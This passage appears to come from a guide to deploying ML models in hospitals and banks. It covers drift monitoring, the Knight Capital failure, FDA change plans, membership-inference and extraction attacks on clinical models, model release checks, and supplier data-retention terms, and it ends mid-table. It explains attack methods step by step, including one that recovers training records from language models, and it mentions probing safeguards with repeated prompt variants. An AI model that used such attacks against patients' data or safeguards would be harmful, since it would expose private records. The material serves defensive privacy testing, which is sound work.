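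Once a model is in use, its own effects distort the outcomes used to check it. If a nurse responds to an alert and the patient recovers, the alert looks like a false alarm. If a bank declines a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. The bank can ask a sample of affected customers whether they tried to make the payment. Hospitals have no such easy remedy, and Wong and colleagues describe the way models change clinicians' behaviour as a widely recognised difficulty with no standard solution.

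### Measuring drift

Outcomes can also arrive late, since a customer may take weeks to report a fraud. In the meantime, a team can check whether the data coming in still resemble the data the model learned from. Credit-scoring teams have long used the population stability index (PSI) for this. They divide one input, or the model's score, into bands and compare the share of cases in each band then and now:

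PSI = sum of (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the predictor's patients have become older since training.

| Age | Expected share | Actual share | Actual − expected | ln(actual / expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50% | 30% | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| 50 to 70 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Over 70 | 20% | 40% | +0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
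| **PSI** | | | | | **0.24** |

A band that shrinks gives two negative numbers, whose product is positive, so changes in different bands can't cancel out. If a band was empty in the training data, the formula divides by zero. Teams usually avoid this by merging bands or giving the empty band a tiny share.

As a rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate change worth investigating, and anything higher means a major change. Some teams set the upper limit at 0.2, which would make the change in this example major instead of moderate. These limits do not account for the number of cases. If a ward sorts its 90 patients a month into ten bands and compares them with a large training set, chance alone will produce an average PSI of about 0.1. A small ward should therefore use fewer bands or longer periods.

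The index can't show whether accuracy fell, because its formula doesn't include outcomes. Suppose the predictor is wrong for 5% of patients aged 70 or under and 10% of those over 70. The shift in the table would raise its overall error rate from 6% to 7%. If the predictor were equally accurate at every age, the same shift, with the same PSI of 0.24, would leave its error rate unchanged.

Accuracy can also collapse while the index stays at zero. If criminals switch from large payments to small ones, and honest customers happen to offset this by making more large payments and fewer small ones, the spread of payment amounts is unchanged, but a small payment no longer suggests an honest customer. Recent outcomes therefore need checking even when the PSI is low, as well as after an alert. Drift may also have affected Epic's first sepsis model. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis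 Looks Much More Doable Now* cites an analysis by the news outlet STAT, which found that the model's predictive value had dropped significantly over time.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Drift usually leaves time to react, but a faulty software release may not. Banks rarely publish their validation reports, so some of the best evidence on financial errors comes from regulators' investigations. One of the most detailed accounts is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings. The case predates today's AI and involved ordinary trading software, but a model that acts automatically could fail in the same way.

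Knight was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. One of its systems split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function of this system called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005, its engineers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete. After the move, Power Peg would no longer stop, but the engineers didn't retest it.

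In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (an on-off setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians installed the code in stages from 27 July, but one technician missed one of the eight servers. No procedure required a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

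On 1 August, the first day of the programme, Knight's systems began emailing staff the error "Power Peg disabled" at about 8:01 a.m., and sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders for trades it had already completed. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

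Senior staff noticed almost at once that a huge position was building up in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the orders continued. They then removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

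Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. It also paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

Knight had had a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added a test data check to a checklist. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only an exact repeat and not asking whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

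### Controlling changes

The SEC concluded that simply double-checking the installation could have prevented the disaster. A fuller set of controls for the bank's fraud model or the hospital's predictor would have five parts.

The first is versioning. A version should include the weights, the code that prepares the inputs, the alert threshold, the settings and anything else that affects the answer. Each server can report a digital fingerprint of what it is running, and the release should stop unless all the fingerprints match. This check would have exposed the mismatch on Knight's eighth server in seconds. Engineers should also delete code they no longer use, or retest it whenever they change something it relies on.

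The second is a trial run alongside the old system. The new model scores live cases for a few weeks, but only the project team sees the results. Clinicians can then review the patients on whom the two models disagree. Wong and colleagues ran the old sepsis model silently behind the new one, so they could compare the two directly on the same patients. They would have preferred to test both silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. A silent trial can't show how nurses will respond to a new pattern of alerts.

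The third is a staged release, for example to one ward or to 1% of card payments. Each stage needs to include real cases of the kind the change affects. Knight installed its code in stages over a few days, but the exchange's programme had not yet begun, so Knight couldn't see how its servers would handle the programme's orders.

The fourth is a stop switch, with a rule for when to use it. The bank might stop the fraud model automatically if the model declines three times as many payments as usual for ten minutes, and let a named person on each shift stop it without asking permission. Stopping a model also has drawbacks, so the bank and the wards have to decide beforehand what will replace it. The bank could fall back on a few fixed rules, and the wards could return to scoring vital signs by hand.

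The fifth is rollback to the last version that worked. Knight's attempt failed because the engineers restored the old code while orders with the reused flag kept arriving. A team should therefore restore the code, settings and data format together, and rehearse this in advance. If the engineers don't yet understand the fault, they should stop the system before rolling it back.

### FDA's predetermined change control plans

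A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application to the FDA. If the hospital group's predictor counts as a device, the group might have to apply every time it retrains the model to correct for drift, which would discourage retraining.

With a predetermined change control plan, a device maker describes future changes in its application. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which followed a December 2024 edition. The guidance covers all three of FDA's main routes to market and includes a flowchart for deciding what to do about a change (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

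FDA recommends that a plan contain three parts, which the hospital group could fill in like this:

- **A description of the changes.** Once a year, the group will retrain the predictor on the latest two years of adult ward records, with the same inputs.
- **A protocol for making them.** The group will test each new version on records from the most recent three months. It will release the version only if it catches at least as many deteriorating patients as the old one, with no more false alarms, in every age group. The protocol also covers how the group will inform the wards and monitor the result.
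- **An assessment of the impact.** A new version might do better on average and worse for patients with rare conditions, so doctors will review those cases separately.

In the 2024 edition, FDA advised makers to list only a few specific changes that they can test. Makers should also state whether software or people will make them, and whether every site gets the same version, which would matter for a model like Epic's that each hospital tunes on its own records. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, so the group couldn't use its plan to extend the predictor to surgery planning.

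If a retrained model fails the test, the group can keep the old one. Releasing the retrained model anyway would depart from the plan and probably require a new application. FDA warned that such a departure would generally put the device in breach of the law, and that the agency could seize the product or seek a court order.

Few makers use these plans so far. Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Of those 43, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for, including a way to notify users. The researchers call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. Some makers may not intend to change their models, but they still need to monitor them, because an unchanged model can become less accurate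 as its patients change.

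## Deciding whether a trained model may leave the environment

After the deterioration predictor passes validation, the hospital group still needs a reviewer's approval to take it out of the secure environment. An accurate model can fail this review, because its accuracy on new patients doesn't show how much information its weights contain about the patients whose data trained it.

### Why a model is harder to clear than a table

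Reviewers have decades of practice with tables. Each cell has to cover a minimum number of people, such as ten. A table also shouldn't reveal a fact about everyone in a group. If all 14 patients in a row had hepatitis C, anyone who knows that a neighbour is in that row learns the neighbour's diagnosis. The reviewer also has to compare each table with earlier ones. If one table counts 412 patients with hepatitis C and another counts 411 after leaving out a single ward, the two tables together reveal that the ward had one patient with hepatitis C. Software can do some of this work, and *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) describes free tools that assess the disclosure risk of tables, plots and regressions while researchers produce them.

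*Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) points out that people usually can't read a model file, and that most models would be too complex to check by hand even if they could. A reviewer who sees no patient data in the weights therefore still can't tell whether the model is safe to release. The practical alternative is to attack the model and measure how much the attack reveals about the training data.

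Three kinds of attack matter most:

- **Membership inference** works out whether a given person's record was in the training data.
- **Attribute inference** fills in a missing fact about someone, such as a diagnosis.
- **Extraction** recovers passages or whole records from the training data.

Most testing starts with membership inference, which *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes as the most general form of leakage. Learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis if the model was trained on patients of an HIV clinic, but only that they once stayed in the hospital if it was trained on every inpatient.

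### Membership inference step by step

The attacker starts with a person's record, including the answer the model should give. The simplest attack uses the model's loss, which measures how wrong the model is. For a yes-or-no prediction, the loss is usually −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A probability of 97% gives a loss of 0.03, and 50% gives 0.69. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the attacker guesses that a record with a low loss was used in training.

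This attack confuses familiar records with easy ones. Any reasonable predictor will be confident that a healthy 30-year-old with a broken wrist won't deteriorate, whether or not it has seen that patient before. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, solved this with comparison models, also called shadow models, in their likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA):

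1. Collect records similar to those the target model learned from.
2. Train many comparison models on random selections of these records, so that about half the models train on the person's record and half don't.
3. Note how confident each comparison model is in the correct answer for that person.
4. Fit one bell curve to the results from models that trained on the record, and another to the results from models that didn't.
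5. Query the target model about the same person.
6. Divide the height of the first curve at the target's result by the height of the second. If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, guess that the person was in the training data.

The attack usually converts confidence to the scale ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where the values follow a bell curve more closely. Suppose the target model is 97% confident about two patients, which is about 3.5 on this scale, and every curve has a standard deviation of 1.

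| | Patient with a rare illness | Typical patient |
|---|---|---|
| Average for models that trained on the record | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average for models that did not | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Target model's result | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 20 | about 0.9 |

The same 97% is strong evidence about the first patient and almost none about the second. A version of the attack that needs less computation trains only models without the person's record and checks whether the target model is surprisingly confident on that record, but it is usually weaker.

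### Why testers count true positives at a low false positive rate

Average accuracy is a poor measure of these attacks. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies a particular 0.1% of people perfectly and guesses at random about everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both average 50.05% accuracy, but the first completely exposes some people, while the second is practically useless.

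In one real case, a simple loss attack on an image classifier was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be training data, only 48% had been in the training data. The attack was good at recognising images the model had not trained on, which harms nobody.

They therefore recommend setting a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, and reporting the true positive rate at that setting. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attack flags as members, and the true positive rate is the share of members that it flags. If an attack guesses at random, the two rates are equal.

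Most of an attack's flags can be wrong even when its false positive rate is low. Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 2% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and someone runs it on 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data. It correctly flags 20 members and wrongly flags 99 of the 99,000 others, so only 17% of its flags are right. If half of the 100,000 were members, it would flag 1,000 people correctly and 50 wrongly, and about 95% of its flags would be right.

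What the attacker already knows therefore matters as much as the attack. Someone who already suspects that a colleague attended a certain clinic is closer to the second case. Even in the first case, a flag raises the chance that a person was a member from 1% to 17%, which might be enough for a blackmailer or a journalist to investigate.

### The limit that differential privacy sets

Simulated attacks test only the methods people have thought of, while differential privacy mathematically limits how much any attack on the model can reveal about an individual training record.

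Let *D* and *D*′ be two training sets that are identical except for one person's record. Let *S* be any set of models that training could produce. A training method is differentially private, with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), if for every such *D*, *D*′ and *S*:

P(training on *D* gives a model in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(training on *D*′ gives a model in *S*) + δ

Epsilon limits how much one record can change the probability of any training outcome. Delta is a small allowance for cases outside that limit, and it should be far below one divided by the number of people in the data.

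The limit on membership inference follows directly. Choose any attack and any patient, and let *S* be all the models for which the attack would call that patient a member. If the patient's record was in the training data, the probability of getting such a model is the attack's true positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives:

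true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

If a membership inference attack has a false positive rate of 0.1% and delta is negligible, an epsilon of 1 limits its true positive rate to 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%. If the attack flags a record that had a 1% chance of being in the training data, that chance rises to at most about 2.7%. With an epsilon of 8, the same calculation gives a limit of 298%, which is not a useful guarantee because a true positive rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

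Training usually achieves this by capping how far each record can move the weights at each step and then adding random noise. The noise also hides some of what the model should learn. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on logistic regression models that predict which cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. The data covered 2,269 patients in six groups. The attack used a model's probabilities to guess which of the six groups the model had trained on, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

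| Epsilon | Highest possible true positive rate at 0.1% false positives | Model's AUC on the largest group | Attack's correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | No limit | 0.74 | 91% |
| 100 | No useful limit | 0.74 | 86% |
| 10 | No useful limit | 0.73 | 78% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.58 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.51 | 54% |

At an epsilon of 1, the model is only slightly better than chance. At 10, it is almost as good as without protection and the attack does noticeably worse, but the formal guarantee is weak. Small neural networks lost more, falling from an AUC of 0.77 to 0.66 at an epsilon of about 10. Some of that loss came from changes to the training procedure, not from the noise. The AUCs were measured on patients in the training data, so they don't show how the models would do on new patients.

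The hospital group could probably use a lower epsilon than these researchers did, because the noise matters less when a model learns from more records. The same is true of the bank, with its millions of card payments. But confirmed frauds are a tiny share of those payments, and noise tends to obscure rare patterns first. The bank should therefore measure how many more frauds a private version of its model misses, since overall accuracy could barely change even if the model missed many more.

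Both organisations also need to check what a supplier's epsilon covers. If it covers a single note and a patient has 12 notes, an epsilon of 1 becomes 12 for the patient. The guarantee should apply to all of a patient's notes together, or all of a customer's payments together.

### The case that the threat is overstated

Two 2026 papers from the same Spanish university argue that membership inference is a weak threat in practice. In the first, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and two colleagues trained image classifiers in three ways and repeated the likelihood-ratio attack with 256 comparison models. They suspected that earlier tests had used severely overfitted models, meaning ones that had learned the quirks of their training records as well as the general patterns.

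| Training method | Accuracy on new images | True positives at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original tests | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| With more measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| With those measures, starting from a model already trained on other images | 97.0% | 0.5% |

Better training made the classifier both more accurate and more private. On a set of shopping records, however, measures against overfitting reduced the attack's true positive rate from 4.5% to 0.8%, but accuracy on new records also fell, from 94.9% to 93.2%.

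The attack was also less reliable when the researchers made the attacker choose the threshold without seeing the target model's results on its own training data. They aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001%. With the second training method, an average of 91% of the images the attack flagged were members if 10% of the candidates were, and 67% if 1% were. Repeated runs also flagged different images, so one run is a poor way to identify which patients need protection.

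The second paper, by Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, sets five conditions that an attack on a predictive model must meet to be a real threat:

- The training data must make it possible to learn something new and sensitive about a person.
- The model must not be badly overfitted.
- The model must be good enough for someone to use in practice.
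- At least 95% of the attack's flags must be right when 10% of candidates are members.
- The attack must be affordable.

None of the leading attacks they reviewed met all five. They conclude that organisations that rely on these attacks to measure risk may give up accuracy for protection they don't need.

The first and last conditions seem too strict for hospitals. The researchers argue that an attacker can be certain of a person's diagnosis only if the training data cover a whole population, in which case everyone already knows who is in them. But they accept that membership alone can expose someone when the data come from a source such as an addiction programme. They also class any attack that needs two or more comparison models as high-cost. That is fair for large neural networks but not for logistic regressions, because a laptop can train hundreds of them in minutes.

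The 95% requirement is also hard to meet. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attack would have to catch 17% of all members. But a patient would still have reason to worry if their employer were 70% sure they had a psychiatric diagnosis. Jebreel and Sánchez themselves say that moderate precision doesn't eliminate the risk.

### Tests on models that learned from health records

Most of the sceptics' evidence comes from images. Tests on health records give mixed results that depend heavily on the kind of model and what the attacker already has.

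In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which question-and-answer pairs had been used to train Llemr, a language model that answers questions about hospital records. They tested 10,000 pairs from the training data and 10,000 from outside it. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 1.46% of the training pairs, barely better than the 1% expected from guessing. Rewording the questions and answers made little difference (1.59%), so an attacker wouldn't need the exact text. However, these attacks used no comparison models, and a stronger attack might identify more.

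*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* reports a similar test of a model trained on sequences of medical codes. The model was slightly more confident about patients in its training data, but the difference was not statistically significant. Given only a patient's age, it was little better than chance at predicting sensitive diagnoses.

Individual cases were more troubling. When the researchers described a 48-year-old with a history of falls and almost nothing else, 31% of the histories the model predicted included a diagnosis of alcohol abuse. Two of the rare diagnoses they tried also led it to predict closely related mental health or substance abuse conditions. Such predictions may come from general medical patterns rather than memorised records, so the researchers suggest changing an identifying detail, such as the patient's age, and running the prompt again.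 If a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model has probably memorised a patient's data.

A particular concern is that a model may reveal whether a small group of patients was in its training data. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues tried to tell whether models trained on 964 patients had also been trained on another 35. With the weights of a logistic regression averaged over many training runs, they were right every time. With only its probabilities, they were right 92% of the time, and with only its yes-or-no answers, 51%. Developers often average models to make them more stable, but this also removes random variation that helps to hide a small group. The same test revealed almost nothing about the training data of neural networks. The researchers had the records of all the groups and knew how the models were built, but an outsider might not have this information.

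Language models that learn from notes can leak far more. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to help with diagnosis, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. When they gave it the beginning of each record to continue, it reproduced 3,192 identifiers from the records across the 10,000 outputs: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. In 200 outputs that closely resembled the source, reviewers found 30 identifiers that the detection tool had missed, and 98 other sensitive details, such as histories of substance abuse.

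The researchers deliberately left identifiers in the records, so a model trained on notes with fake names would reveal fewer real identifiers. The attacker also needs to have part of the record already. When the prompt grew from 50 to 500 tokens, the share of outputs that copied at least 30 consecutive tokens rose from 2% to 28%. Some of the copied text was standard wording, since 7% of outputs at the longer prompt length copied that much even before fine-tuning.

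This experiment also weakens the argument that good training prevents memorisation. In a second model, memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, but diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. A team that stopped training at the most accurate point would still release a model that had memorised some patients' records.

The two sides mostly describe different models and different patients. The sceptics' results concern well-trained classifiers, and their review explicitly covers only predictive models. Even in such models some records are still at risk, and Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, explain that the most exposed are those the model would have got badly wrong if it had not trained on them. In a hospital, these are likely to be the unusual patients.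 Small datasets make this worse, as *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes. The hospital group can therefore expect its predictor to have a low average risk but leave a few patients exposed, and its summariser to have a much higher risk.

### A procedure for clearing a model

The group can clear a model in four stages, starting with the cheapest.

**1. Teams can choose safer settings before training.** Preen and Smith studied models built from decision trees, which sort patients into small groups through a series of questions. They found that the riskiest settings on one dataset were also the riskiest on others, and that risk was unrelated to accuracy. A team can therefore often avoid risky settings without losing accuracy. Smith, Preen and colleagues built this idea into SACRO-ML, a free set of tools for secure environments (*Safe machine learning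 model release from Trusted Research Environments*, 2022). It warns researchers about risky settings, such as the common default that lets a tree create a group with only one patient. The environment's staff set the limits in a file that researchers can't edit.

**2. Check the structure of the finished model.** Preen and Smith adapted three checks from the rules for tables and regressions:

- The number of training records should exceed the number of adjustable values in the model by at least ten.
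- Each group of patients that gets the same output should reach a minimum size.
- The model should never be almost certain. With a minimum group of ten and 10,000 training records, any predicted probability below 0.1% would fail.

Models that fail these checks are usually vulnerable, but some vulnerable models pass, so the checks can justify rejecting a model but can't show that it is safe. The first check is of little use for language models, which would always fail because they have billions of adjustable values. The reviewer should also look inside the model file, because some types of model, such as nearest-neighbour models, store records from their training data.

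**3. Attack the model.** SACRO-ML includes the likelihood-ratio attack and a worst-case attack, in which the attacker learns from the model's outputs on the real training and test records. The worst-case attack is deliberately stronger than a realistic one because nobody can stop people from trying new attacks on a released model, and the reviewer needs some idea of how bad those could be.

The tools also test attribute inference. They remove one value from each record, use the model to guess it, and compare the results for training and test patients. If the attack correctly fills in smoking status for 9% of training patients and 3% of test patients, the ratio is 3. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model is leaking information about individuals, by the same logic as the EDPB's John Smith test. SACRO-ML then writes a report for the reviewer.

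An attack that flags only a few people can look accurate by chance. If half of the records were in training and an attack flags ten people, random guessing would get at least eight right about 5% of the time. Preen and Smith therefore recommend calculating how likely a result is to arise by chance.

The group also needs to run extraction tests on the summariser. It can prompt the model with the first lines of notes from training patients and from similar patients whose notes were not used in training, then count the identifying details the model reproduces for each set. It can also add a few invented patients to the notes before training and later check whether the model can complete their records, since any match must come from memorisation.

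Cost limits how much of this testing is possible. If the predictor trains in one hour on a server that costs $25 an hour, 100 comparison models cost $2,500. If the summariser takes 100 hours, 100 comparison models cost $250,000. Researchers are looking for cheaper methods. Dodd and colleagues estimate an attack's success from the model's losses on training and test data alone. For image classifiers, their typical error was 3.6 percentage points. The estimates are therefore not accurate enough for approving a model, but they may be accurate enough for deciding which models to test first. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) found that statistical patterns in the weights also track the risk, and calculating them requires no patient data.

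**4. Deciding who gets what.** As with validation, the group should set its limits in advance. It can also send a failed model back for retraining with stronger protection.

| Decision | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Release the weights | The tests stay within the limits, and the recipients can protect the file | The predictor moves to the group's own ward servers |
| Allow restricted queries | The model is useful, but its weights could reveal too much | The summariser runs on a locked-down server, and ward staff see only summaries of their own patients |
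| Refuse | Even ordinary use exposes patients | A summariser inserts details from one patient's notes into another's summary |

Restricting queries helps only if the restrictions are tight. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues tested LORIS, an immunotherapy model that anyone can use on a US government website. The page rounds its results, but they recovered approximate values for the model's coefficients by querying it. Their attack identified the cohort of patients used to train the model, although it also gave a high score to a closely related cohort used only for testing. For the summariser, the group should require a login, limit the number of queries and log them all.

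### The NIH rule on genomic data

Some data come with rules that apply regardless of test results. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) holds human genomic data that researchers can use only with its approval. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (March 2025) classified generative models trained on these data, including their parameters, as "Data Derivatives", so the restrictions on the data also apply to the models.

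Approved researchers may still develop generative models with NIH approval for that use. They may share the models only with collaborators who are also approved users, and may not keep them after the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project. They also may not paste the data into public AI tools. The notice has no exemption for models that pass privacy tests. It covers only generative models, so it does not settle whether a classifier that predicts disease from the same genomes may be shared or kept.

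NIH described the restriction as a temporary pause when it asked the public for comments. In December 2025, NIH (2025) also proposed broader changes to its policies on controlled data. A team that uses these data should check the current terms before training, because a hospital can't use a model that the team has to delete when the project ends.

### When weights count as personal data in Europe

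The EDPB's 2024 opinion, which set the two conditions for an anonymous model under European law, calls for regulators to examine how the developer tested the model, including tests for membership inference, attribute inference and the reproduction of training data. A developer without records of these tests will struggle to show that its model is anonymous, even if it is. The reports from the clearing procedure therefore serve as legal evidence as well as a safety check.

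The opinion sets no maximum true positive rate, so the scientific dispute is also a legal one. Under the GDPR's preamble, organisations should consider the means someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. Jebreel and colleagues rely on this to discount attacks that cost as much as training the model. Dodd and colleagues link the same standard to measuring how many people an attack can identify confidently, which puts more weight on the few exposed patients. The opinion's concern for each person in the training data seems closer to the second reading, but a regulator could reasonably accept that a very expensive attack is unlikely.

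If the weights are personal data, anyone who holds them in the EU needs a legal basis and has to secure them as they would patient records. These duties would apply to the Dublin clinic to which the hospital group plans to license its predictor, even if all the training patients were American, because the GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU wherever the people in the data live. The group could instead keep the weights in the United States and send the clinic only scores, but the clinic would then have to send its patients' records across the Atlantic, which needs its own legal justification.

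## Using a model or service from an outside supplier

Many hospitals and banks use a model that another company runs and will never train their own. They send it records and get back a summary or a score. The supplier holds the model's weights and receives the records, so the customer needs to know who keeps a copy of each record and for how long.

### Where one request leaves data

Suppose the hospital group gives up its own summariser and buys the service from OpenAI or Anthropic. A doctor clicks "summarise", and the hospital's software sends the patient's record to the supplier's API, the interface through which other programs use the model. That one request can leave data in several places:

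- **Logs.** The hospital may log the prompt itself. By default, OpenAI also keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days to detect abuse.
- **Caches.** Suppliers save some of a model's intermediate calculations so that it needn't reread a long record for the next question. OpenAI may keep these, encrypted, for up to 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic holds them in memory until a timer runs out.
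- **Stored state.** One of OpenAI's main interfaces keeps responses for 30 days unless the customer turns this off. Uploaded files stay until someone deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer has set.
- **Human review.** A small group of reviewers may read content that automated checks have flagged.
- **Subcontractors.** OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its US and European addresses.
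- **Outside tools.** If the summariser looks something up through another company's service, that company's retention rules apply to whatever it receives.
- **Later training.** Both suppliers promise not to train on business customers' data unless the customer opts in. At Anthropic, a setting called Development Partner Mode does this, so the group should check that nobody has switched it on.

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer approved customers "zero data retention", which removes most of the copies they would otherwise keep of customer data. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety checks, and may keep content to comply with the law or combat misuse. Even under zero retention, OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected matches for manual review. A children's hospital that sends clinical photographs should ask how OpenAI handles false matches.

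### What a business associate agreement covers

HIPAA requires a business associate agreement (BAA) before the group sends a supplier any ePHI. This contract limits what the supplier may do with the data. It requires the supplier to safeguard the data, report breaches, hold subcontractors to the same terms, and return or destroy the data when the contract ends, if feasible. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer BAAs for their APIs.

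A signed BAA doesn't cover everything the supplier sells. Anthropic excludes connectors to services such as Gmail and Google Drive, although a hospital's administrator can turn them on. Its tool for fetching web pages qualifies for zero retention but not for the BAA, and Anthropic warns that a request can succeed without being covered. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists file storage and fine-tuning, but the company's BAA doesn't cover live web searches through the API.

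Coverage also depends on where the hospital buys the model. Anthropic processes the data for Claude Platform on AWS, while Amazon processes it for Claude on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* excludes services bought through an outside cloud provider, but the company's API documentation lists several cloud products that can qualify for coverage. The hospital should get written confirmation of coverage for the exact product it is buying.

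The BAA creates duties for the hospital too. Under a November 2024 version of OpenAI's healthcare addendum, customers agree to test the service for accuracy in their own use and to let only qualified staff use the results. They also accept that the service is not intended for use as a medical device, which could rule out building the deterioration predictor on it.

### Other terms to agree beforehand

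The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) sets out terms that a hospital should seek. The table compares some of them with OpenAI's healthcare addendum and *Data Processing Addendum*, and with Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) and *Commercial Terms of Service*. Large customers may negotiate better terms.

| | The council's recommendation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
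|---|---|---|---|
| **Subcontractors** | Right to approve or reject them | 30 days to object to a new one | 15 days to object, after which silence counts as consent |
| **Audit** | Right to audit security controls | Audit results are confidential to OpenAI | Outside auditors' reports on request; customers may normally run one audit a year, at their own expense |
| **Notice of a breach** | 24–48 hours, for example | "Promptly" | Within 48 hours |
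| **Deletion at the end** | Certificate of destruction | Certificate on written request | Within 30 days, except for legal duties, disputes and combating misuse |
| **Limit on liability** | Mutual protections | $1 million or three times a year's fees, whichever is greater | One year's fees |

The council's recommendations and Anthropic's standard terms differ most on how a supplier can end its service. The council recommends at least 12 to 18 months' notice before a supplier withdraws a product. Anthropic's terms let it end the contract with 30 days' notice, and suspend the service if one of its own vendors stops supplying it. A hospital that can't negotiate a longer notice period needs a replacement it has already tested, or a way to work without the tool.

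The contract needs a separate clause on model changes. The council suggests 30 days' notice of routine updates and 72 hours for security patches, plus a right to delay or reject an update. Anthropic's terms promise 30 days' notice of most changes to the contract, but this doesn't help if the model starts summarising differently. OpenAI offers some models as dated versions, so the hospital can at least record which one it validated.

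Where a supplier stores and processes data depends partly on the customer's settings. OpenAI can store customer content in any of ten regions, but it runs models locally only in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. If a British hospital selects the UK, OpenAI stores its records there but may process them elsewhere. Account and usage data may also leave the chosen region.

Anthropic's 2025 addendum would also be a problem for the Dublin clinic because the schedule describing the data lists "None" under special categories of personal data, which under the GDPR include health data. The clinic should have that entry corrected before it sends any patient records.

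### Retention rules that changed within three months

Even a checked contract can go out of date quickly. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, including for customers who had zero retention on other models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one gets past the safeguards.

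Customers in regulated industries objected. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft had restricted its staff's use of the models. By September, Anthropic had announced a system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's cloud storage, and OpenAI had announced a similar one. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Wells Fargo's security chief said that the bank keeps custody of its data while Anthropic runs the detection.

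This arrangement reduces the data the supplier holds, but the bank then has another store of sensitive prompts to protect. Anthropic's older zero-retention arrangement still doesn't cover these models unless the company expressly authorises their inclusion. A customer therefore needs to recheck retention whenever it switches models, even if the contract stays the same.

### The evidence to demand at each phase

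The council divides a supplier relationship into seven phases, numbered from 0. For the bought summariser, the hospital group would collect roughly the following.

| Phase | Evidence |
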